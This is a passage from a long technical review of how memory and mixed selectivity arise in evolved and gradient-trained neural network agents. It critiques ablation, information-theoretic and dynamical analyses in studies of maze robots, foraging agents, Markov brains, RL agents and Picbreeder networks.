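The sensor results are harder to reconcile. Shuffling the camera image lowered the score by 0.44 points, more than half of the 0.70 lost by shuffling the recurrent weights. The intervals for the camera and for the intact robot do not overlap. A standard test based on the printed intervals gives p ≈ 0.0001 for the camera and p ≈ 0.0009 for the proximity sensors, both below the threshold. Zou and colleagues used a rank-based test, which can give a different answer when scores are skewed, as they are here. Still, the robots appear to have depended on their cameras and proximity sensors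 to some extent. Missing a strict threshold would not show that they were independent of these sensors.

The weight results have a different problem, which is that they don't separate driving from memory. Robots with shuffled weights scored between 2.84 and 2.95, which is what a random chooser would score if it had time for only two or three trips. They also used nearly all of the 5,000 steps. Reshuffling the weights 15 times a second would make almost any controller drive badly, and a slower robot collects fewer rewards whether or not it remembers anything. The doors and the built-in wall avoidance probably explain why the scrambled robots found any rewards. The ablations do show that the robots needed their evolved weights to drive well.

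### The claim of mixed selectivity

Zou and colleagues base their claim that the units had mixed selectivity and conjunctive coding on the sensor ablations. They reason that if performance didn't depend on any one type of sensor, the neurons were probably combining several.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the sensor results are taken at face value. How well a robot copes with losing a sensor depends on whether its sensors are redundant, which is a separate matter from how single units respond. Suppose half the units in a network respond only to the camera and half only to the proximity sensors, and either half can steer the robot alone. Shuffling one type of sensor would do little harm, even though no unit mixes the two. If every unit instead multiplied a camera signal by a proximity signal, all the units would be mixed, but shuffling either type of sensor would ruin the network's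 performance.

The units almost certainly mixed their inputs, because every sensor fed every tanh unit. But the same is true of the random networks in the first generation, so we can learn little about evolution from it.

Zou and colleagues looked at the activity of single units across the maze and found that the units did not seem to carry place information. Some were very active, some were silent and some oscillated. Information about place and route appeared only in the population. Conjunctive coding is a more specific claim, because a population can contain both kinds of information without any conjunctive units if some units vary with place and others with route.

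Zou and colleagues did not test for interactions in single units, and none of the three kinds of evidence from the two-object experiment with monkeys is available for these robots. They did save the activity of all 50 units and the robot's position at every step, which is the data needed for a first test. One could check whether a unit's response to the robot's position in the first corridor depends on the route the robot will take, after removing the effects of the sensor readings, and then repeat the analysis with shuffled weights.

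### Later versions

The work also appeared as a two-page poster at a 2021 conference on evolutionary computation and as a chapter of Zou's thesis, but neither version adds a new analysis of the units. No independent group seems to have replicated the work.

The thesis adds new evolutionary runs modelled on Edward Tolman's experiments on latent learning, in which rats that had explored a maze without food found their way quickly once food appeared. For the first 50 generations, Zou removed the reward term from the fitness function but still scored completed routes and penalised repeats. For the next 50 generations, the maze contained between one and four rewards, with ten runs for each number.

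With two or three rewards, the best exploring robots improved much faster than the best robots in control runs that had rewards from the start. With one or four, the best exploring robots had no obvious advantage, although their population average was better in every case. But the comparison was between generations 51 to 100 of the exploring robots and generations 1 to 50 of the controls, so the exploring robots had 50 extra generations of selection for almost the same behaviour. This could explain the whole advantage.

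The analogy with Tolman's rats is also loose. A rat explored, learned and later used what it had learned within its lifetime, whereas the robots' weights changed only between generations. No robot could sense a reward, so adding food to the maze changed only the scoring and the time limit. Zou leaves the analysis of the units' activity before and after that change for future work.

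## Other evolved networks: fitted to rat recordings, or selected on memory tasks

Some researchers evolve networks so that their units fire like neurons recorded from rats, while others, like Zou and colleagues, evolve controllers to do well at a task. We can infer little about one kind of network from mixed selectivity in the other, because the two fitness functions reward different things.

### Networks selected to resemble rat neurons

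Rounds, Alexander and colleagues (2018) evolved spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as real neurons do, to match recordings from the retrosplenial cortex of rats (*Conjunctive Coding in an Evolved Spiking Model of Retrosplenial Cortex*). They report that mixed selectivity was "not built into the optimization method" and emerged from copying the firing patterns. In simulated experiments, the networks tolerated the loss of particular inputs, encoded new routes immediately, resolved conflicts between inputs and adapted to new task demands without retraining.

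The method comes from *An Evolutionary Framework for Replicating Neurophysiological Data with Spiking Neural Networks* (Rounds, Scott and colleagues, 2016). The evolutionary algorithm sets the parameters of a learning rule, which changes each connection according to the relative timing of spikes in the two neurons it joins. Each network then uses this rule to learn its own weights. Its fitness depends on how well its firing rates match the recorded ones.

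Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Spatial Representations in Hippocampal CA1 and Subiculum Emerge in Evolved Spiking Neural Networks*, applied this method to recordings from rats running the triple T-maze. Their networks had 640 excitatory units, 160 inhibitory units and 482 inputs, which supplied the rat's recorded position, head direction, speed and rate of turning. The algorithm evolved 20 parameters in populations of 15 networks for 50 generations. To score a network, it paired each recorded neuron with the most similar unit not yet paired and added up the correlations.

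After 50 generations, the average correlation was 0.63 for 295 neurons from CA1 and 0.56 for 382 from the subiculum. The best networks in the first generation already reached about 0.48 and 0.36, partly because the best matches were drawn from 640 varied units. Chen and colleagues also compared whole populations, using how similar each population's activity was between each pair of places in the maze. This is a fairer test because it includes the unpaired units.

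| Similarity to the recorded population | CA1 | Subiculum |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved parameters and learning | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Random parameters and learning | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| No evolution or learning | 0.26 | 0.12 |

For the subiculum, most of the resemblance came from the learning rule, and evolving its parameters added only 0.09.

### Why a good fit says little about task selection

Selecting networks for their correlation with recorded neurons favours mixed selectivity whenever those neurons have it, even if the fitness function doesn't explicitly reward it. Suppose a recorded neuron fires only when two binary variables are both 1, so its responses in the four conditions are 0, 0, 0 and 1. A unit that responds to one variable has a correlation of 0.58 with this neuron, a unit that adds the two reaches 0.82, and only a unit with the right interaction between them reaches 1. The rat study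 that Rounds, Scott and colleagues cite is titled *Retrosplenial cortex maps the conjunction of internal and external spaces*, so mixed selectivity in the fitted networks is unsurprising.

In the two models by Chen and colleagues, for example, the amount of mixing depended on which neurons the experimenters chose to copy. The models had the same structure and the same kinds of input. In the CA1 model, most of the weights from head direction and movement were near zero, while the position weights were near their maximum. In the subiculum model, all four kinds of input had many weights near the maximum. This agrees with the recordings of Ledergerber and colleagues, who found much more mixing in the subiculum, and is a success for the models as descriptions of the two areas.

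Random wiring alone would have produced some mixing. Each excitatory unit had a 10% chance of a connection from each of the 450 position inputs and each of the 32 inputs for head direction or movement. Before any learning, about 97% of the units would therefore have received at least one head-direction or movement input, along with roughly 45 position inputs.

Chen and colleagues infer conjunctive coding because removing two or more kinds of input sharply reduced the resemblance to the recordings. This inference has the same weakness as Zou and colleagues' sensor ablations, since a population of pure units could also stop resembling the recordings if it lost half its inputs.

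Evolution may not be necessary for the retrosplenial result. Rounds's doctoral dissertation, *Sparse Coding, Dimensionality Reduction, and Synaptic Plasticity*, applied nonnegative matrix factorization to the same data. This statistical method approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few nonnegative parts. It gave similar results and a similar model of what the area does, without spiking units or an evolutionary algorithm.

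The simulated experiments of Rounds and colleagues are more informative than the mixed selectivity itself, because they show what a population with this kind of code can do. The networks encoded new routes immediately, but this result needs to be compared with unfitted networks, because a random network that receives the rat's position and movements would also respond to a new combination of them with a new pattern, without any learning.

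The networks in both models received the rat's recorded behaviour as input and did not control its turns, so neither model tests working memory as a controller would use it.

### One neuron that looked like a map

In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (1999, published in a journal in 2001), Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin selected agents only for how well they foraged. Each agent lived for 150 steps on a 30-by-30 grid, with 30 pieces of food in a 10-by-10 zone in the south-west corner and 250 pieces of poison across the whole grid. The agent could detect an object in its own cell or the three cells ahead, but it had to stand on the object to tell food from poison. Its fitness was the pieces of food it ate minus the pieces of poison, divided by 30.

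The controllers were recurrent networks of 15 to 50 neurons, each either on or off. Some agents also had a sensor for their position on the grid. Successful agents, with or without it, alternated between exploring, mostly in straight lines, and grazing, when they turned to inspect nearby objects and stayed in a small area. A single "command neuron" controlled switching between the two.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues established this by holding the neuron on or off. One agent without a position sensor normally took 24 steps to return to the food zone after leaving it. When they held the neuron on, the agent kept exploring and took 94 steps to return. Holding it off made the agent graze and return in 15 steps, but it needed 114 steps instead of 56 to first find the zone. Intervening on a neuron gives much better evidence of what it does than correlating its activity with the agent's behaviour.

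In agents both with and without a position sensor, the command neuron was usually off inside the food zone and on far away from it, so its activity looked like a map. When the experimenters moved the food to the northern wall, the agents with the sensor kept grazing in the empty south-west corner, and their scores fell to nearly zero. In the agents without it, the area where the neuron was off moved with the food, and they foraged as well as before.

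The neuron in the second case was a short-term memory of eating. A meal switched it off, and at each later step it had some chance of switching on again. Once on, it kept itself on until the next meal. In the best agent, this chance was about 51% when the agent sensed a wall and 8% otherwise. An agent that kept finding food therefore kept grazing, while one that found none soon went exploring. These agents scored well above both a hand-written program without memory and agents trained by reinforcement learning without memory, so they beat the stricter kind of baseline that Carvalho and Nolfi's robots showed was needed.

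An experimenter who recorded only in the original arena could have called both neurons maps of the food zone, and would have missed that one agent sought a fixed corner while the other stayed wherever it had recently eaten. The agents that kept returning to the corner are an early example of the problem Langosco and colleagues later demonstrated with agents trained to collect a coin.

The command neuron in the agents with a position sensor also responded to heading. When an agent faced east, for instance, the area where the neuron stayed off extended further east of the food zone, which helped the agent turn back after leaving by accident. This looks like conjunctive coding of place and direction, although the agents had no direction sensor. A delay could produce the same effect. An agent facing east just outside the zone has often just walked out of it, so a neuron that responded to the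 agent's position one step earlier would still be off. Testing whether heading still affects the neuron after accounting for the previous position would distinguish the two explanations.

The single command neuron was common but not universal. When the food zone was in the middle of the arena, agents also switched between ways of moving, but no single neuron controlled the switching.

### Other ways of remembering

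Capi and Doya (2005), in *Evolution of Neural Architecture Fitting Environmental Dynamics*, gave a robot a task closer to alternation. It had to visit a nest and then alternate between two sites that supplied food and water. The robot's preceding state alone did not determine its next action, so it needed some record of its earlier actions. Capi and Doya compared several kinds of network, in simulation and on a real robot. The most successful was modular, with a recurrent layer whose units excited their neighbours. Units that excite one another can hold a bit, as in the two-unit loop described for Zou and colleagues' network. The designers had therefore supplied part of the memory mechanism before evolution began, although the score did not explicitly reward memory.

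*Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior* (2012) reports that short-term memory evolved in recurrent networks even though the evolutionary algorithm had no special provisions for it. The agents pursued several goals, and their networks chose between alternative actions by one of two mechanisms. In one, a signal circulated through recurrent connections and combined with the current sensory input. The other used slow oscillations. An experimenter who looked only for steady activity during a delay might miss the oscillations.

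Agents that evolved in a noisy environment became more flexible and collected more reward than agents that evolved without noise. Noise may make it harder for an agent to succeed with a fixed sequence of movements, but the study's result alone doesn't establish this.

### Measuring what an evolved network represents

Watching an agent and recording its units can leave open how much it knows about its surroundings. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, define a measure for this:

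R = I(E : M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | M, S)

Here E is the state of the environment, M is the state of the network's internal and output units, and S is the current sensor reading. H(E | S) is the uncertainty about the environment once the sensor reading is known, and H(E | M, S) is the uncertainty once the network's state is also known. R is therefore the number of bits of information about the environment that the network's state adds to the sensor reading.

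Suppose a robot has to alternate between two arms and has visited both equally often. If one of its network's units stores the last arm visited, and its sensors give the same readings at the junction on every trial, R is 1 bit for that variable. If the robot instead stores the last arm in its distance from the wall, and its sensors measure that distance exactly, R is 0. R can therefore distinguish a memory inside the network from one that the sensors can detect from the robot's position.

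However, a positive R doesn't require lasting memory. A unit that only passes on the previous sensor reading can carry information about the environment that the current reading doesn't contain. Marstaller and colleagues therefore also measured R in 100,000 random networks, which gives a baseline for R without evolution.

The agents evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and each agent had four sensors with a gap in the middle, so it had to compare readings from different times. The study used two kinds of 16-node network, one with tanh units and the other, called a Markov brain, with binary nodes connected by evolved logic gates. Each kind evolved in 200 runs of 10,000 generations. On average, fitness and R rose during evolution in both kinds. Eighteen of the Markov brains reached a perfect score, while the best tanh network made 77 of 80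 decisions correctly.

The correlation between R and fitness was 0.55 across the 200 final Markov brains, but −0.10 and not significant across the tanh networks. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that memories are harder to form in tanh networks.

The measurement may be part of the reason. To calculate R, they reduced each tanh unit's activity to one bit, recording only whether it was above or below zero. If a unit stored "left" as 0.2 and "right" as 0.8, both would become 1 and the difference would be lost. They argue that this step introduces no bias, but their derivation assumes the activity is divided much more finely than into two halves. Reducing the activity to one bit can only hide information about the environment, so the true R of the tanh networks could be higher. The same caution applies to using R on evolved recurrent controllers like those of Zou and colleagues' robots.

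### An interaction that can be read from the wiring

Some nodes in one of the perfect Markov brains carried information mainly about a single feature, such as the block's size, while others carried information about several. This alone isn't proof of mixed selectivity, since features can be correlated during a trial. But the logic gates make it possible to write down exactly what each node does. Two of the rules are

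node 6 (next) = not node 4, and (sensor 0 or node 6)

node 4 (next) = (sensor 2 and node 6), or (neither sensor 2 nor node 5)

Node 6 is a one-bit memory. Sensor 0 switches it on, it keeps itself on, and node 4 switches it off. When node 5 is on, node 4 comes on only if sensor 2 detects the block while node 6 is on. Node 4 thus has nonlinear mixed selectivity for a current input and a stored bit, though the agent was selected only for its decisions about blocks.

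Again, though, such interactions are likely by chance. Ten of the 16 possible logic gates with two inputs and one output have an interaction, so a gate chosen at random would be nonlinear and mixed about 62% of the time. The combination of a latch with the input it needs is more interesting than the interaction itself, and removing or replacing that gate would show whether the agent depends on it.

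Marstaller and colleagues traced each final network back through its ancestors to follow how the information in each node changed over the generations. There is no comparable analysis of Zou and colleagues' robots. The same approach could show whether a mixed unit appeared when the score improved or was already there by chance.

### Prediction without a prediction target

Selecting agents on a task can produce internal structure other than memory of the past. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, trained agents that could see their environment only some of the time. At the remaining steps, a second network, the world model, took the previous observation and action and produced a substitute observation. The agent could not tell real observations from substitutes. Both networks were trained for task reward alone, using a population-based method related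 to evolution strategies, with no reward for accurate prediction.

In the main task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. It still succeeded when it saw only 10% of the frames, and it succeeded about half the time when it saw 5%. To find out what the world model had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new agents entirely inside it and then moved them to the real task. Some of these agents could swing the pole up and balance it briefly, so the world model had captured part of the task's dynamics.

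When the agent could see most frames, no useful world model developed, because it didn't need one. Even the useful models were inaccurate, and in one the pole came to rest at a slant. Balancing a nearly upright pole is easy and required only an occasional real observation, so the model mainly learned how to swing the pole up. Freeman and colleagues also show that a simple controller for a pole that starts upright can be designed from a random, badly wrong model and still work in reality.

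The experiment supports the view that optimizing for a score can produce internal structure that the score doesn't measure, as long as the task requires that structure. But the designers had built in a channel for it. The agent received the world model's output as an observation, so the output could most easily be useful by resembling a real one. An ordinary recurrent controller has no such channel, and its units could support the same behaviour without resembling a prediction.

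### Memory in the body, the weights or the surroundings

An agent can store information about the past outside the activity of its units. Ziemke and Thieme (2002), in *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, evolved simulated wheeled robots on six T-maze tasks. A light on one side of the corridor indicated which way the robot should turn later. In the simplest task, the robot had to turn towards the side where the light had been.

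Their network could store information by rewriting the weights between its sensors and motors whenever a "decision unit" became active. In the simplest task, the evolved robot never used this ability. It followed the left wall to the goal if the light had been on the left, and otherwise drove to the far wall of the junction and turned right. In a maze with two lights before two junctions, the robot rewrote its weights after a light on the left and then drove diagonally. The angle at which it met the far wall depended on where it had begun to turn, and that angle helped determine what it did at the first junction.

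The hardest task is the most relevant to reading an agent's memory. The robot again saw two lights before two junctions, but the second light now meant that it should turn the other way. It changed its weights once per trial. Three of the four combinations of lights led to the same new weights, and in one of those three the change came only at or after the first junction. If the combinations were equally common, the new weights alone would carry at most H(0.25) ≈ 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to identify both lights. In three of the four cases, the sight of a wall, not a light, triggered the change. Ziemke and Thieme conclude that the weights reflected what the robot would do more than what it had seen. Someone who searched the units' activity for a lasting record of the lights could easily conclude that this robot had no memory, even though it reached its goal.

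Memory can also lie outside the agent. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) formally defines an agent as externalising memory to objects in its environment if no agent of the same design and equal or smaller capacity can perform as well in a copy of the environment without those objects. The extra capacity needed to match the agent's performance without them is an upper bound on the amount of external memory. In simulations, reinforcement learning agents met this definition when they could see certain kinds of path, most clearly the shortest path to the goal.

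The definition is broad enough to include a path that someone else has marked on the floor. Such a path is more like a signpost than a memory, since it contains no information about what the agent did earlier. In the experiment where the path formed as the agent interacted with its environment, the path is closer to memory in the ordinary sense. For a maze robot, the relevant objects would be ones it had changed on earlier visits, such as a door it had closed or food it had eaten.

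An experimenter can find out where a robot keeps a memory by disturbing one possible store at a time after the cue has disappeared:

- **Activity.** Reset the units to a neutral state while leaving the robot where it is.
- **Weights.** Restore the weights to their values at the start of the trial, if they can change during it.
- **Body.** Move the robot to a standard position and heading before the junction.
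- **Surroundings.** Remove or swap any marks that differ according to what the robot did earlier.

If the robot then chooses at chance, it probably relied on the store that the experimenter disturbed. But the disturbance could also have made it drive badly, so the experimenter should try the same change in a maze that doesn't require memory.

A robot may keep the information in two places, in which case it could pass all of these tests. The experimenter can put the two stores in conflict, for example by copying the network's activity from a trial with a left cue into a robot that has seen a right cue and is still in the position that followed from it. The direction the robot then turns would show which store has more influence. Carvalho and Nolfi's best recurrent robot recovered from some displacements but not others, which suggests that the more influential store may vary from trial to trial.

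### When selection favours a robot without memory

Memory may also fail to evolve. In *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors*, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2014) adapted a T-maze in three ways, so that agents had to communicate, remember or learn. Selection for task success often ended in simple behaviour that involved none of these. They attribute this to deception, in which the fitness function leads the search towards behaviour unrelated to the solution.

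Suppose, for example, that a robot sees signal A or B, then signal X or Y, and must turn left after A followed by X and right after any other pair. If the four pairs are equally common, the possible strategies score as follows.

| Strategy | Correct turns |
|---|---|
| Always turn right | 75% |
| Turn left after A, whatever follows | 75% |
| Turn left after X, whatever came before | 75% |
| Turn left only after A and then X | 100% |

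A robot that evolves a perfect memory for the first signal gains no fitness until it combines that memory with the second signal. If the new connections make it drive slightly worse before then, selection will remove them. The foraging task of Aharonov-Barki and colleagues probably rewarded partial memory more, because even a memory that lasts a few steps keeps an agent near food it has just found. This may be why memory evolved readily in that task but not in many T-mazes.

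Lehman and Miikkulainen had more success with novelty search, which selects agents for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of how well they do. It often produced the communication, memory or learning that the task required. Novelty search doesn't explicitly select for memory either, but it can preserve intermediate steps that don't yet improve the score. The experimenter still chooses what counts as different behaviour. For instance, if the algorithm compares the turns that robots make after different signals, it will favour robots whose turns depend on the signals, which is closer to selecting for memory than it may seem.

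An experimenter can check whether selection has produced a memoryless solution by comparing the recurrent networks with networks that have no internal state. If the recurrent networks do no better on new trials, they have shown no benefit from memory. The experimenter can then add to the population a hand-built network that stores the signals. If its descendants take over, the fitness function rewards memory and the search had failed to find a network that uses it. If they die out even though they solve the task, something else in the score or the mutations must work against them.

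## Does the training method change the internal structure?

Most agents whose goals people want to check learn by gradient descent. Evidence from evolved networks applies to those agents only if evolution and gradient descent tend to produce similar internal structure. A fair test would change the training method while keeping the task, the score and the network's design the same. The available comparisons fall short of this in different ways, and each measures a different property, so their results can differ without contradicting one another.

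### One memory task, two training methods

*Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* (Hintze and Adami, 2022) comes closest to a fair test. The networks had to identify a block in a row of four pixels. The block was large or small, bright or dark, and on the left or right, giving eight kinds. It appeared for two of four time steps, starting at the first, second or third, so there were 24 sequences. When it appeared at the first step, the network had to remember it through two blank steps.

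Hintze and Adami trained 50 networks by backpropagation and evolved another 50, each in its own population of 100. Each network had 16 recurrent tanh units. All the networks in both groups identified every block correctly.

Evolution and backpropagation both used the squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones, although the fitness function also counted correct answers. Evolution therefore used target outputs, which Zou and colleagues' robots didn't have. The study compares two ways of searching for weights, with nearly the same feedback. The networks had about 450 weights, each with a 1% chance of mutating, so a typical offspring differed from its parent in four or five weights, whereas backpropagation adjusts all the weights together.

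To follow information through the networks, Hintze and Adami measured transfer entropy. For units i and j, it is

T(i→j) = H( j′ | j ) − H( j′ | j, i )

The symbols i and j stand for the units' current states, and j′ is j's next state. T is the number of bits by which knowing i improves a prediction of j′ that already uses j. If j copies i, and i is on or off at random, T is 1 bit. But if j′ is the exclusive-or of two random units, T is zero for each unit alone and 1 bit for the two together. A measure restricted to pairs of units would miss this kind of nonlinear mixing, so Hintze and Adami measured transfer between groups.

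Evolution and backpropagation produced similar distributions of weights. In the evolved networks, however, small groups of units carried significantly more of the information transfer, and performance fell less when the experimenters disturbed the weights. This robustness probably comes from mutation. A network that breaks after small changes leaves few good offspring, so evolution favours networks that tolerate them, while backpropagation does not select for this tolerance.

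More focused transfer could make a memory easier to find in an evolved network, as it was in Aharonov-Barki and colleagues' foraging agents, which had a single command neuron. More focused transfer doesn't mean that each unit encodes fewer variables, because a small group of units can mix variables as thoroughly as a large one. As in Marstaller and colleagues' study, reducing each unit's activity to one bit could also have hidden finer differences. Because Hintze and Adami matched the networks on accuracy rather than squared error, one set may have been further along in training than the other.

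### Stable cycles under both methods

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of similarity. Each agent attempted the same maze or game level several times in a row and kept its hidden state, the activity of its recurrent units, between attempts. The mazes were 10-by-10 grids with about 30% of the cells blocked, and the agent saw only the 3-by-3 area around itself. Its score depended on the length of its last path, so it did best if it explored early and remembered the way. Li, Wu and colleagues trained the maze agents with evolution strategies and the game agents with PPO. The games included CoinRun, in which Langosco and colleagues' agent ran past the coin.

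After a few attempts, an agent typically settled on one route, and its hidden state traced a closed loop once per attempt. Li and colleagues interpret these loops as limit cycles, repeating paths that attract nearby states. To test whether the loops were stable, they ran each agent twice, with a tiny disturbance in the second run, and tracked the gap δ between the two runs over K steps:

λ = [ log(δ₁/δ₀) + log(δ₂/δ₁) + … + log(δ_K/δ_(K−1)) ] / (K−1)

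The gap shrinks if λ is negative and grows if it is positive. If the gap shrinks by 1% at every step, λ is about −0.01, and only about 0.004% of the gap remains after 1,000 steps, the number they used. The values for trained agents were concentrated below zero, while untrained networks had positive values.

A negative λ shows stability, but it doesn't distinguish a cycle from a fixed point. The evidence that the agents moved in cycles comes from plots of the hidden state, which returned to within about 0.00001 of its starting value after each lap.

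Li and colleagues did not test every training method on every task. They plotted λ for evolution strategies on mazes and for PPO on the game Jumper with two types of recurrent network. They also showed example loops from evolution strategies on games, but without stability measurements. This gap matters less for a claim of similarity than it would for a claim of difference, because a structure that appears when both the method and the task change can't depend on one particular method. But the design can't show that the method has no effect, because a difference between the tasks could offset the effect of the method.

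A bigger problem is that the set-up makes cycles very likely. An agent that repeats a route receives the same inputs on every lap, and a network that recovers from disturbances will settle into a repeating response to them. Li and colleagues prove this for a network in which each step reduces the distance between any two states to at most a fraction q of its previous value. Over a lap of T steps, the distance falls to at most q^T of its starting value, so all the states converge on the same cycle. With q = 0.9 and T = 20, at most about 12% of the distance remains after one lap and 1.5% after two.

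They do show that training matches the network's activity to the actions that sustain its rhythm, though the rhythm itself comes from the repeated task. They started a trained network from 100,000 random states and replayed the inputs from one route each time. Many of the resulting cycles were stable but produced the wrong actions, so an agent controlling its own movement couldn't have kept them going. A few clusters of cycles produced the right actions, and random networks had no such clusters.

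The trained networks recovered from every disturbance but could still store a memory, because they had many cycles, and the one a network was in depended on the route it had learned. A network with a single cycle would eventually lose all information about its past. Similar routes had similar cycles in both evolved and PPO-trained agents. Li and colleagues compared the layout of the cycles in the two kinds of agent along ten dimensions, and the correlation was above 0.7 on all of them. For a random network forced to produce the same actions, the correlations dropped off after the first three dimensions. They also gave agents the part of the hidden state that matched the route and randomised the rest. The agents then typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250, which is good evidence that this part of the state stores the route.

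These results support the view that agents trained in different ways can store similar information in similar dynamics. Li and colleagues did not test how single units respond to combinations of variables, so it remains unknown whether the training method affects mixed selectivity. The results may not extend to Zou and colleagues' robots. Evolution strategies use an estimated gradient, so they are closer to PPO than to the algorithm that evolved those robots. The inputs to a maze robot that avoids repeating its last route would also vary between trips. If it followed a fixed order of four routes, its hidden state could complete a cycle once every four trips.

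### Learning from rewards or from correct answers

In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) compared networks trained by reward, using PPO, with networks trained by supervision, which gave them the correct output at every step. Both methods use gradients, but reward, like a fitness score, gives the network no target output. Each network had 250 recurrent units and received two noisy streams of evidence, each of which could favour either of two choices. A context cue showed which stream to judge, and the network had to report its choice after a delay. Training stopped when a network reached 95% accuracy.

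To see how the networks encoded the evidence, Kononov and colleagues presented it continuously until the activity settled. Each unit was either silent or passed on its summed input unchanged, so the network was linear while the same units stayed active. Its behaviour then depended on the eigenvalues of the weights among the active units, which determine how much particular patterns of activity grow or shrink at each step. If all the eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, the activity settles at a fixed point. If the largest are a complex pair with magnitude above 1, the activity spirals outwards until some units switch on or off, and it can end up oscillating.

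Networks trained by reward had significantly more oscillating solutions, mainly when the evidence was weak, while supervised networks almost always settled at fixed points. The same difference appeared in a simpler task without a context cue.

However, the results depended strongly on the starting weights, which Kononov and colleagues drew uniformly from between −δ and δ. A larger δ led to many more oscillations under reward but made little difference under supervision. For n active units with such random weights, the largest eigenvalue has a magnitude of about δ√(n/3). With half of the 250 units active, this exceeds 1 once δ is above roughly 0.15, and most eigenvalues of a random matrix are complex. Networks with a wide spread of starting weights therefore tend to oscillate before training. Training by reward may have created few of the oscillations and just removed fewer of them than supervision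 did.

Other differences could have contributed. The supervised networks had a target at every step, which before the decision was to wait. PPO also trains a prediction of future reward, and the two methods may have changed the weights by different amounts before the networks reached 95%. Kononov and colleagues argue that the oscillations help the networks weigh ambiguous evidence, because the oscillations appear as performance improves. They did not test whether suppressing the oscillations lowers performance, and they acknowledge that this experiment is needed.

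They also state that mixed selectivity developed without explicit instruction, but they report no test for interactions in single units. Their grouping of the units does imply an interaction. Units in one group are active whenever the relevant stream favours a particular choice, say left. Suppose stream B favours right. Changing stream A from right to left then turns such a unit on if A is the relevant stream, and has no effect if B is. The unit's response to stream A depends on the context, so it has nonlinear mixed selectivity for stream A and context. But an experimenter who described the trials by "relevant evidence" would say the same unit has pure selectivity.

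### Units that learn to predict reward

An evolved controller doesn't need to predict its reward, while many reinforcement learning agents do. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, show that learning to predict reward can shape the recurrent units. They trained agents with 128 recurrent units on a non-match task, in which the agent sees one of two stimuli, waits, and must then choose the other. Normally, the agent uses the same recurrent units to predict reward and to choose actions. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues gave each job its own recurrent network.

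The two networks developed very different activity. In the network that predicted reward, some units ramped up or down during the delay and others peaked at a particular moment, and their activity was almost the same after either stimulus. In the network that chose actions, units oscillated, and their activity differed between the stimuli. Many of the divided agents failed to learn the task, so the successful ones may not be typical. Still, untrained networks had no ramping units, which suggests that training produces the ramps. There is less reason to expect ramps in an evolved controller, unless its task requires measuring time.

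Time cells, which are units that peak at particular moments, are weaker evidence of learning because nearly all units in untrained networks passed the standard test for them. Removing time cells or ramping units lowered performance by about as much as removing randomly chosen units, so neither label identified the units that mattered most to behaviour. This result contrasts with the single command neuron in the evolved foragers. The contrast fits Hintze and Adami's finding of more focused transfer in evolved networks, but the tasks and networks were too different to attribute it to evolution.

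Lin and colleagues trained 50 agents on a spatial version of the task, which is closer to a rat's maze. The agents moved around a triangular arena that they saw from above. A stimulus appeared on the left or right, and after a delay the agent had to go to the other side. Some units fired at particular places, and how strongly they fired there depended on the earlier stimulus, much as in splitter cells. This dependence appeared only in agents that had to remember the stimulus. When the left side was always correct, activity was similar after both stimuli.

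Lin and colleagues describe this as conjunctive coding of time, place and stimulus, but their statistical evidence does not fully support that description. They measured how much information the units carried about the three variables together, then shuffled one variable at a time. Shuffling place significantly reduced the information (p = 0.00001), but shuffling time (p = 0.117) or stimulus (p = 0.144) did not.

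The agents' freedom to move may explain both this result and the resemblance to splitter cells. If an agent waits in a different place after each stimulus, its position already reveals the stimulus, so shuffling the stimulus removes little extra information. The agent would then be offloading memory onto its position, as Carvalho and Nolfi's robots did. As in the rat studies, small differences in the agents' paths could also mimic splitting, so a fair test would compare the units' activity at matched positions and times. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce units like those found in rats, but Lin and colleagues had no evolved agents for comparison.

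### The same picture from two different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, make the bolder claim that networks can behave almost identically while being organised in radically different ways. Each of their networks draws a single picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. Plotting one hidden unit's activity across all the pixels therefore shows how that unit responds to every input the network will ever receive. Such a complete map would be impossible for a robot with a camera.

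The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next generation by changing the parents' networks, sometimes adding units or connections. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

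In the Picbreeder network, the units' maps became symmetrical in the early layers, and different units corresponded to features such as the skull's eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing single weights distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. They call the copies' representations fractured, because separate parts of the network handle a regularity that could be represented once, and entangled, because features that should vary independently change together.

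Entanglement is close to mixed selectivity, but fracture is a different property. For example, if four neurons each fire for one combination of remembered colour and current view, their code for colour is fractured, because a readout trained on one view fails on the other. By these standards, the evolved picture networks were less mixed than the gradient-trained ones. This counts against the idea that evolution favours mixed selectivity, but the networks differed in much more than their training method.

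| | Picbreeder skull | Gradient-trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No fixed target | Reproduce the finished skull |
| What guided the changes | Visitors' choices | Error in the pixels' colours |
| Size of the network | Grew from a small start | Full size throughout |
| Path | Symmetry, then a face, then the skull | Directly towards the skull |

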